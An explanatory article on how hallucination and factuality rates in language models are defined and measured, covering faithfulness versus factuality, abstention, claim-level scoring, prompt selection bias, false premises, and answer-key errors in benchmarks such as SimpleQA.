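# Measuring factuality and hallucination rates in generated text

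## What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact although it is false or lacks support. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models generate text by predicting likely continuations, so they can produce a wrong birth date as fluently as the right one. Well-known examples include invented court rulings and references to papers that don't exist. Definitions vary in breadth. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding, while other researchers count only confident false answers.

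A hallucination rate measures how often hallucination occurs. It depends on the model, the questions asked, what the answers were checked against and how hallucinations were counted. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), therefore treats hallucination as a property of a configuration: the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of text being judged. Published rates for similar models range from under 1% to over 80%, and explaining the differences requires looking at the procedure as well as the model.

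### Factuality and faithfulness

Suppose a news item reads, "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899, will close for repairs on Monday." A model that summarises the item might write "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." This is true, but nothing in the item supports it. The model might also write "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." The item supports that claim, but the claim is false because the tower opened in 1889.

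Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the facts about the world. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is whether a source text or image given to the model supports the statement. The sentence about Paris is factual but unfaithful, and the sentence about 1899 is faithful but not factual. Either can count as a hallucination, depending on which property is being measured.

Researchers from different traditions disagree about whether a true answer that contradicts its source is a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who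 works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formally defines the two criteria for questions with a stored answer. Under the faithfulness criterion, a response is a hallucination if the stored answer fails to support at least one of its claims. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if at least one claim contradicts the stored answer or is a specific factual claim that is false. The two criteria agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but they differ on a correct answer with a true detail added. If the question is who wrote *Emma* and the stored answer is "Jane Austen", then "Jane Austen, who also wrote *Persuasion*" is a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

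An older distinction sorts errors by their relation to the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the source document did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one system summarising a BBC article about the London mayoral race wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentioned Khan only as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document lacks, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith. Later surveys simplified these definitions, and in the version now in common use, intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors add claims that cannot be verified from it.

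An extrinsic hallucination can be true. For example, one system correctly dated an election to 2016, although the article it was summarizing gave no year. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and argued that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

It still has none, and the meanings of the terms have since shifted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use "intrinsic" for errors that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for errors that contradict the training data or external reality. By these definitions, the correct "2016" is not a hallucination. Two papers can therefore both report extrinsic hallucinations under definitions that differ on whether a true sentence can count as one.

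### Whether an admission of uncertainty counts

A model that answers "I don't know" makes no false claim about the question, but it also fails to give the right answer. Definitions of hallucination rate differ on which of these matters.

The disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable is partly about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and a ground-truth function, and proves that no language model used as a general problem solver can avoid it. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) objects that "I don't know" differs from the ground truth but should not simply count as a wrong answer, and that a model could avoid many of the supposedly unavoidable errors by giving it. Kalai and colleagues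 define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors, though it would be useless.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, go further and exclude hedged answers. They count a wrong reply that opens with "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, because the hedge warns the reader to check it. Their audit of 91 papers found that the literature has not settled on this rule.

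A hallucination rate can depend heavily on whether it includes responses in which the model declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts these separately, classifying each response as aligned with the facts, hallucinated, or abstained. Two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave aligned responses 38.80% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. If every response that wasn't correct had counted as a hallucination, both models would have had a rate of 61.20%.

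Other studies change the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for medical assistants, uses

hallucination rate = incorrect responses that are not refusals ÷ all incorrect responses,

where a refusal to answer an answerable question counts as incorrect. Applied to the *KGHaluBench* figures, this formula gives about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma, from the same responses. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a response as a hallucination if the model answered when it should have abstained. In one of its tests the model gets no supporting evidence and should abstain on all 100 questions, so even a correct answer from memory raises the rate.

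Leaving admissions of uncertainty out of a hallucination rate seems right if the aim is to measure how often readers will see a false claim. But a model can then lower its rate just by declining to answer more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each abstained on about half of the *KGHaluBench* questions. A hallucination rate calculated this way means little without the abstention rate.

### The steps of a measurement

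Under any definition of hallucination, measuring the rate takes six steps: choosing prompts, collecting responses, splitting them into units, finding evidence, giving each unit a verdict, and turning the verdicts into a score. An invented example shows how much discretion each step allows.

An example prompt asks for a five-sentence biography of Ilse Varnholt, an imaginary engineer. A real test would use hundreds of names, and the result would depend partly on the mix of famous and obscure people, whichever model was tested.

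Collecting one response per prompt takes the least work, but a second run may produce a different response. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, it gave three different dates, all wrong, even though they had asked it to answer only if it knew.

Next comes the unit. The evaluator could judge the biography whole, sentence by sentence, or claim by claim, a claim being a short statement that can be true or false by itself. The last sentence below contains three claims: that Varnholt retired in 1984, that she died in Odense, and that she died in 1990. (An evaluator who kept the place and year of death together would count two, and nothing in the text forbids that.)

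The evidence source here is an encyclopedia entry on Varnholt. A person or a judge (a language model used to give verdicts) compares each claim with the entry and labels it supported, contradicted or undetermined.

| Sentence of the response | Claims | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt was a Danish engineer from Aarhus. | 3 | 3 supported |
| She graduated from Copenhagen's technical college in 1946. | 2 | 1 supported, 1 contradicted (the entry gives 1944) |
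| She designed the Rovsund Bridge, which opened in 1958. | 2 | 2 supported |
| The bridge won her a national medal, and she later taught in Aarhus. | 2 | 1 supported, 1 undetermined (the entry mentions no medal) |
| She retired in 1984 and died in Odense in 1990. | 3 | 3 supported |

The score is all that remains, and the same verdicts yield several.

| What counts as an error | Rate by claim | Rate by sentence | Rate by response |
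|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or undetermined | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Contradicted only | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Each of these figures is valid. The 17% is the share of the text that lacks support, and the 100% is the share of biographies that a reader could not fully trust. Liu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if even one of its claims is false. Kalai and colleagues adopt the same rule for simplicity, but add that for something like a biography it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination, based on the number of errors.

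The hallucination rate per response also rises with length. If each claim had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, a response with *n* claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate per claim, that is about 11% for 12 claims and 39% for 50. Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model with a low error rate per claim can still have a high error rate per response.

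The hallucination rate also depends on how the medal is counted. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark with several hallucination tests, counts a claim as a hallucination if its sources cannot verify it, as in the upper row of the table. Liu and colleagues would mark the medal as unknown and not count it as an error, as in the lower row. If a newspaper archive recorded the medal, the claim would be marked as supported and the rate in the upper row would fall to match the lower row, even though the model's text was the same. If the biography had said that Varnholt "may have won" a medal, Liu and colleagues would not allow an evaluator to shorten this to the claim that she won one.

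### From word overlap to judges with web search

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to neural machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers soon adopted the term. Their usual automatic score, ROUGE, dates from 2003 and measures word overlap with a human-written reference, so a summary can score well even if it names the wrong person.

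In 2020, Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries from neural systems of the time and one by the BBC's own journalists. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article did not support. If a summary counts as containing a hallucination only when all three marked at least one of the same words, the four systems' hallucination rates ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

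The hallucination rate for the journalists' sentences was 76.9%, though the journalists had presumably not made anything up. Each sentence had originally introduced its article and often contained true facts that the remaining text did not repeat. The figure is correct as a measure of faithfulness to that text, but it would be absurd to read it as the share of sentences that were false.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. Only 26.9% of the best system's summaries were faithful, and adding the unfaithful ones that all three annotators judged true raised this to 34.7%. Roughly nine in ten of its unfaithful summaries did not meet that standard. These models were small by later standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

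Maynez and colleagues' comparison of metrics has held up better. They computed each metric's rank correlation with human judgments of faithfulness, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, reached between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on the variant. A score based on textual entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43, which is moderate at best but much higher than ROUGE. Their metric based on automatic question answering reached only 0.04, and they suspected that errors had accumulated between the stages of the method. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) were more hopeful about question answering and built a faithfulness metric on it in *FEQA*, published the same year.

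These metrics require a source document. Chatbots often work without one and write several paragraphs at a time, so from 2023 researchers turned to scoring their text claim by claim. FActScore is the best-known early method. SAFE followed in 2024 and checked the claims with a search engine. Today's evaluations often use a judge that can search the web.

The old tools are still in use, though. Valjakka and colleagues list four studies from 2024 that tested hallucination detectors on short questions and used ROUGE to decide which answers were correct. One of them accepted any answer that scored above 0.3, and another required at least 0.5 in its main experiments, so an answer that scored 0.4 would count as correct in the first study and as a hallucination in the second.

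## Choosing the prompts

A hallucination rate is an average over a set of prompts, so whoever chooses the prompts largely determines the rate. Models make few errors about subjects that thousands of web pages describe, and many more about subjects that hardly any do. If the prompts fall into *n* types, the overall rate is

*H* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ,

where *h*ₖ is the model's error rate on prompts of type *k* and *w*ₖ is the share of such prompts in the set. The error rates depend on the model, but the shares depend only on the people who built the test. Here is an invented model on two sets:

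| Type of prompt | Model's error rate | Share of set A | Share of set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented subjects | 1% | 97% | 24% |
| Obscure subjects | 26% | 2% | 36% |
| Questions with a false premise | 51% | 1% | 40% |
| **Overall rate** | | **2%** | **30%** |

Few benchmarks state such shares. They count every prompt equally, and the weights are then whatever mix the builders happened to collect.

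Gaps this large do occur. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, a set of questions on well-documented topics. GPT-5.2 had a rate of about 30%, even with web search, on their own 950 niche questions about law, medicine, research and coding. The prompts don't explain all of this difference, because *HalluHard* also uses longer conversations, requires citations, and counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it.

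### Famous and obscure subjects

The effect of obscurity is easiest to see in biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the barely known. They measured rarity by how often a person appeared in the kind of text that models train on. ChatGPT's factual precision (the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported) was 58% overall, but it fell from 80% for the most common names to 16% for the rarest, so the measured error rate depends heavily on which people the prompts name. The precision of Perplexity AI, which could search the web, still fell by half between the most common names and the rarest.

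Those systems are long out of date, and current models can generate far more correct facts about minor figures. But there is always someone more obscure, so a builder can still change the measured rate substantially by choosing which names to include.

### Prompts written by a model

Language models can write test prompts cheaply and in bulk. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and scored the responses with their search-based checker, SAFE. Most of the topics are popular, which makes the set easy. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, had five models answer LongFact prompts and write *FActScore* biographies, then measured how well each model's claims agreed with its own answers to separate short questions. Every model's agreement was lower on the biographies. GPT-4o scored 93%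 on the biographies and 97% on LongFact, while a Mistral model scored 68% and 91%. These scores measure consistency rather than truth, but they also suggest that LongFact is easier.

Models can hallucinate more on model-written prompts than on human-written ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five frontier models recommended software packages that don't exist. All five did so more often on model-written prompts than on questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The paper concludes that the rates on forum questions are lower bounds for real use, but this follows only if real users send prompts like the model-written ones.

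### Prompts from real conversations

Chat logs record what people ask about. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extracted about 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Of these names, 52% had no Wikipedia page, so a test built like *FActScore* would have left them out. All eight models compared on this point did worse on those names. Results also varied by subject; the small model Mistral-7B had a precision of 59% on people and 86% on computing.

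Only the names came from users, however. Every prompt was the same request for a paragraph about the name. The researchers also dropped names for which they found no usable web pages, and those names were probably among the hardest.

A model that declines to answer also changes the set it is scored on. Claude 3 Haiku responded for only 73% of the names and had the highest precision, 93.4% compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o. On the 5,891 names that all five top models answered, GPT-4o was ahead, 95.1% to 93.7%.

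Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, kept the users' own wording. They started with 294,333 distinct opening messages from another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A clustering step discarded nearly half as too specific. Language models then picked out the prompts whose answers a web search could verify, and scored them for clarity and general interest. From the 4,200 that passed, the researchers took the 1,000 with the worst responses in the log, by this score:

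(unsupported claims + ½ × undecidable claims) ÷ √(verifiable claims).

The prompts all came from users, but only about one in 300 was kept, and those are far from a random sample. The score divides by the square root of the number of claims, which favours prompts that draw long answers. If 10% of claims are unsupported and none are undecidable, a response with 25 claims scores 0.5 and one with 100 claims scores 1.0. Giving undecidable claims half weight also favours prompts about matters of taste.

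The set groups its prompts into three tiers by the strength of the models that originally answered them. With the same checker, GPT-4o's precision was 76% on the hard tier and 92% on the easy one.

### FACTORY: hard prompts checked by people

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *FACTORY* that automatic construction had left faulty prompts in both LongFact and *FactBench*. A model can lose points on such prompts without getting any fact wrong. One LongFact prompt is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the United States existed. Another is "Who is Emilia Chico?", about a person too little known for anyone to answer. In the hard tier of *FactBench*, 16% of prompts contain subjective words such as "best" or "top", and one is a request for the strongest countries in a video game.

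The researchers built their own set from Wikipedia titles. For each title they retrieved documents and had a language model write questions, then dropped any question whose answer wasn't in the documents. Llama models answered the remaining questions, and an automatic checker scored the answers. The researchers kept only the prompts on which the models' precision was below 60%.

Thirty-nine annotators then reviewed the remaining prompts, spending about five minutes on each. They checked that the prompt asked for facts, made sense on its own, had a stable answer in trustworthy public sources, and did not invite unsafe responses. They also had to supply a web page with relevant information. They edited or rejected about 20% of the prompts, which left 10,156. The researchers selected 421 of these as a "hard" split, on which some Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%.

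They tested six leading models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and gave each model 20 retrieved passages per prompt. For each model and prompt set, annotators searched the web for support for the claims in 100 random sentences, which took about 12 minutes per sentence.

| Prompt set | Claims that people found to be supported |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% for most models |
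| *FactBench*, hard tier | about 85% |
| *FACTORY*, all prompts | about 75% |
| *FACTORY*, hard split | about 60% |

About 40% of the claims on the hard split were not factual, compared with roughly 10% on the older sets (nearer 15% on the hard tier of *FactBench*). "Not factual" includes claims on which the annotators could not reach a verdict. With 100 sentences per model, any one model's figure could be off by several points, but the gap between 40% and 10% is too large for that to matter much.

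Chen and colleagues also investigated why the prompts were hard. They replaced each detailed prompt with general ones about the names in it, and gave these to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without retrieved passages. Precision rose but stayed below the usual level on older sets. The difficulty therefore came partly from the obscurity of the subjects and partly from the amount of detail the original prompts required.

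### Selecting prompts on a model's failures

*FactBench* and *FACTORY* both keep prompts because some model did badly on them. OpenAI's tests on conversations that users flagged for errors do something similar. This is a sensible way to find hard prompts, but it biases the comparison between models.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and gets 200 wrong. On 100 of the prompts it lacks the fact and fails every time. On each of the other 900 it fails one time in nine, which accounts for the remaining 100 errors. A benchmark made of the 200 failures gives this model an error rate of 100%. If the same model answers those 200 prompts again, it will fail on the 100 where it lacks the fact and on about 11 of the others, a rate of 56%.

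The model has not changed. It failed some of the selected prompts through bad luck rather than ignorance, and the bad luck did not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A successor has a second advantage, because some of the facts it lacks will be different ones, tested by prompts that were discarded during selection. It can therefore look much better on the 200 selected prompts while being no better on the original 1,000.

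In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of selection on language-understanding tasks. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out easy items, then scored all 18 on what remained. On one task, where most models had scored 80–90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the set it had filtered. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models, and strong filters kept more items on which the human annotators had disagreed. The models were small and the tasks weren't about factuality, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on model size or subject matter.

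*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found the matching pattern between versions of Llama and Qwen models. Scores mostly rose on items where the older version had done badly and mostly fell on items where it had done well. Regression to the mean didn't explain all of the change, since the subjects on which scores fell differed between the two families.

For *FACTORY*, this probably makes the scores of the Llama, Claude and GPT models somewhat too low relative to the others. Neither filter used Gemini, DeepSeek or Qwen models, so those models' scores better reflect how hard the prompts are. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model used to filter it.

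### Questions with false premises

"In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won only two. A good answer points this out, and an answer that supplies a year is a hallucination. Models can do well on ordinary questions and poorly on these. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' devices and found that it made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, versus about 26% and 13% for comparable Gemma and Llama models. The on-device model declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so its failure on false premises wasn't part of a general pattern in when it declined.

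The wording of a prompt also affects how often models challenge false claims. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into prompts at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% at the most insistent level.

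How much weight should such questions get? Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false premises in 25% of questions from online forums. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 WildChat questions by hand and found about 13%, whereas some synthetic benchmarks contain nothing else. They then scored methods for handling false premises by

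0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions).

Methods that look for false premises did best on false-premise questions, but they also "corrected" true premises. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 96% of the false premises in a set of cancer questions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. The ranking reversed under the weighted score, where simply asking the model the question worked best.

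### Leaked test items

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then repeat memorised answers, and its error rate on the test will be lower than on new questions of the same kind. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues designed *FactBench* for regular updates partly for this reason.

Models that search the web can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, were retrievable online, but the effect on overall scores was at most 4%. They recommend private test sets, newly generated questions and test environments that block access to the answers.

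Developers may also deliberately tune models to particular tests, but the evidence for this is weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared scores on benchmarks that developers were likely to optimise for with scores on others, and found no statistically significant sign of such tuning. The benchmarks measured general capabilities, however, and a null result can't rule out leakage in any particular factuality test.

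### What a representative sample would require

To measure the hallucination rate in ordinary use, evaluators need to choose which users to represent and draw prompts at random from their use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat reflects the interests of its own users, and their set covers only English. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen expect more false premises in questions about medicine and law, where people often know little about what they are asking. The sample would also have to include the very specific requests that *FactBench* discards. Each prompt would need to keep the conversation leading up to it, since Fan, Delsad and colleagues found that hallucinations become more frequent in later turns.

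A random sample of prompts would need to be large. If 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts lead to an error, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If only 1% of prompts have false premises, the sample will contain about ten of them, too few to judge how well the model handles them.

The usual remedy is to test several hundred prompts of each type and combine the results with the formula at the start of this section, using the shares found in real use. Those shares are then the least reliable part of the calculation. If 13% of a sample of 100 labelled questions have false premises, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. For a model that errs on 51% of false-premise questions and 1% of all others, the overall error rate would be 5% at the low end of that range and 11.5% at the high end. Developers can avoid this problem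 by publishing the rate for each type separately, so that readers can apply weights that match their own use.

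## Short questions with stored answers

The simplest factuality test uses questions that each have one short answer. For example, the stored answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is "Michio Sugeno". A judge compares each response with the stored answer and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a hallucination is defined as a confident false answer, the hallucination rate is the share of responses marked incorrect.

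The people who write the stored answers check the facts in advance, so scoring a model doesn't require splitting its text into claims or searching for evidence. Any mistakes in the stored answers carry over into every model's score.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that soon became an industry standard. Writers had to word each question so that it had a single, indisputable answer. They could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had to specify "which city" or "which company". The answer also had to stay the same over time. For example, a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Writers could not add "as of 2023" instead,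 because the researchers thought this would make the set contrived.

Each writer supplied a web page supporting the answer, then looked at responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the writer had to write a new question.

A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second person thought the answer was disputable or might change, or if all the sources came from one website.

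To estimate how many errors remained in the benchmark, the researchers gave 1,000 random questions to a third person. The judge marked 56 of this person's answers incorrect. The researchers read all 56 and found that the judge was wrong about 15, and that the third person had misread a source or answered incompletely in 13. The other 28 revealed faults in the benchmark, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of it is faulty. One question didn't specify whether it meant driving or flying distance. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable websites disagree.

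The true figure could be higher. If all three people relied on the same mistaken web page, their answers would match and the check would miss the error. This could easily have happened, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

The grading rules are strict about hedges. If the correct answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst, a response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is marked incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two.

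In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and only 36.1% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest.

### SimpleQA Verified

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and corrected part of the answer key. It tracked the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is almost the same as its accuracy.

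| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions that share a source or closely resemble others | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
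| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all leading models answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. It also required numbers to match too exactly. The stored number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was 2,111,578, and the original judge marked 2,111,532 as incorrect. Together, repairing the answer key and accepting wider ranges for numerical answers raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points without any change to the model.

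Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources, four times the original estimate of 3%. They searched harder for conflicts, using models with web access, but their earlier steps had probably also raised the share of faulty questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Good models will all appear to fail a question if its stored answer is wrong, so choosing difficult questions also brings in faulty ones.

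These are some of the results from September 2025, without web search:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the table is a poor guide to what the best models can now recall. Claude Opus 4's low share of incorrect answers again came from abstention. When it did answer, it was wrong about 46% of the time, as often as GPT-5.

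Models scored close to 100% when they could use tools such as web search. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend the set only for measuring what models can recall without tools.

### How errors in the key distort scores

Suppose that a share *e* of the stored answers are wrong. A model's measured accuracy is then

(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*,

where *a* is its accuracy on the sound questions and *m* is the share of the faulty questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 97%. Here is the effect on other models, assuming that none of them ever reproduces a mistake in the key:

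| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 61.2% |
| 10% | 12.7% |
| 2% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

This hardly mattered for the models of 2024, which got most of SimpleQA wrong, but it matters a great deal for strong models. A model with a true error rate of 1% makes half as many errors as one with a rate of 2%, but on this test it appears to make only a fifth fewer.

Errors in the answer key can even reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong stored answers. Model A answers 99% of all the questions correctly but scores only about 960, because its correct answers to the faulty questions are marked wrong. Model B answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, which earns it 951 points. It also repeats the stored mistake on 15 of the faulty questions, because it learned from the same mistaken web pages that the question writers used. It scores 966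 and ranks above A, although it made at least 34 real errors and A made 10.

SimpleQA's ceiling is less rigid than this, because many of its faulty questions have several defensible answers and the key contains one of them. A model loses the point only if it gives a different one. But when the stored answer is false, a model can get the point only by giving that false answer.

### Facts that change

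A correct answer key can also go out of date. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built FreshQA, described in *FreshLLMs*, to test current knowledge. Its 600 questions are divided equally among those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year (such as "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?"), and those with a false premise. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, set a date for reviewing each answer, and promised to update the key regularly.

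Even the type of a question can change. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become an ordinary question if Musk remarried. A correct answer also doesn't prove a model is up to date. In 2023, a model trained in 2021 could correctly name *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama, because the series had also won in 2020.

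Vu and colleagues graded each response in two ways. The relaxed grade depended only on the main answer, while the strict grade required every statement in the response to be accurate and current. In April 2023, the best accuracy without web search was 46.4% under relaxed grading and 32.0% under strict grading. SimpleQA's judge is closer to the relaxed grader. In the Verified version, its instructions are to ignore additional information that does not contradict the stored answer, so a response can get full marks even if it contains an invented detail.

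Another solution is to keep writing new questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test that drew 150 questions from each day's BBC reporting for 14 days in February 2026. The best of six chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. The questions were multiple-choice, however, which is an easier format than SimpleQA's.

Most benchmark builders avoid facts that change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, includes a set of short questions whose answers are either permanent or tied to a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" This keeps the answer key valid, but it leaves out errors caused by outdated information, which users do encounter. *Make money make sense*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that when testers asked about capital gains tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both gave rates that had not applied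 since October 2024. ChatGPT referred testers to a pensions service that no longer exists.

### Questions with more than one answer

People often unknowingly ask questions that have several right answers. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to find every plausible answer on Wikipedia to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the most carefully checked portions, more than half the questions had at least two answers.

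Some short questions are ambiguous and have more than one correct answer. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. A question about the season of *Grey's Anatomy* in which Meredith and Derek get married could refer to season 5, when they marry informally, or season 7, when they marry legally. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified include a version of this question with the word "legally" added to make it clear. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, the most common problem was an unclear reference to an event, as in these two examples (39%). In 23%, a name could refer to more than one person or thing.

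Careful wording alone can't prevent this, because the ambiguity often becomes visible only after some research. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates obviously incomplete questions, such as "Who won?", from those that only someone who knows the subject would recognise as ambiguous. A question writer who has found one release date for a film has no reason to suspect that there is another. If the answer key stores only that date, the other one counts as a hallucination.

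When a question is ambiguous, builders can store every acceptable answer, as *AmbigQA* does, or delete the question. Storing every answer takes much more work, and annotators working separately often came up with different lists. Deleting ambiguous questions gives a cleaner answer key but a less realistic test, because a model isn't penalized for always picking one reading and never mentioning the others.

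### Rules that vary by place

The correct answer to some questions depends on the country. When the Which? testers asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without saying they were in the UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all included information that was irrelevant to British consumers.

The answer can also vary within a country. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but most working-age adults in England pay for them, so a short stored answer to "Do I have to pay for prescriptions in the UK?" would be wrong for some people.

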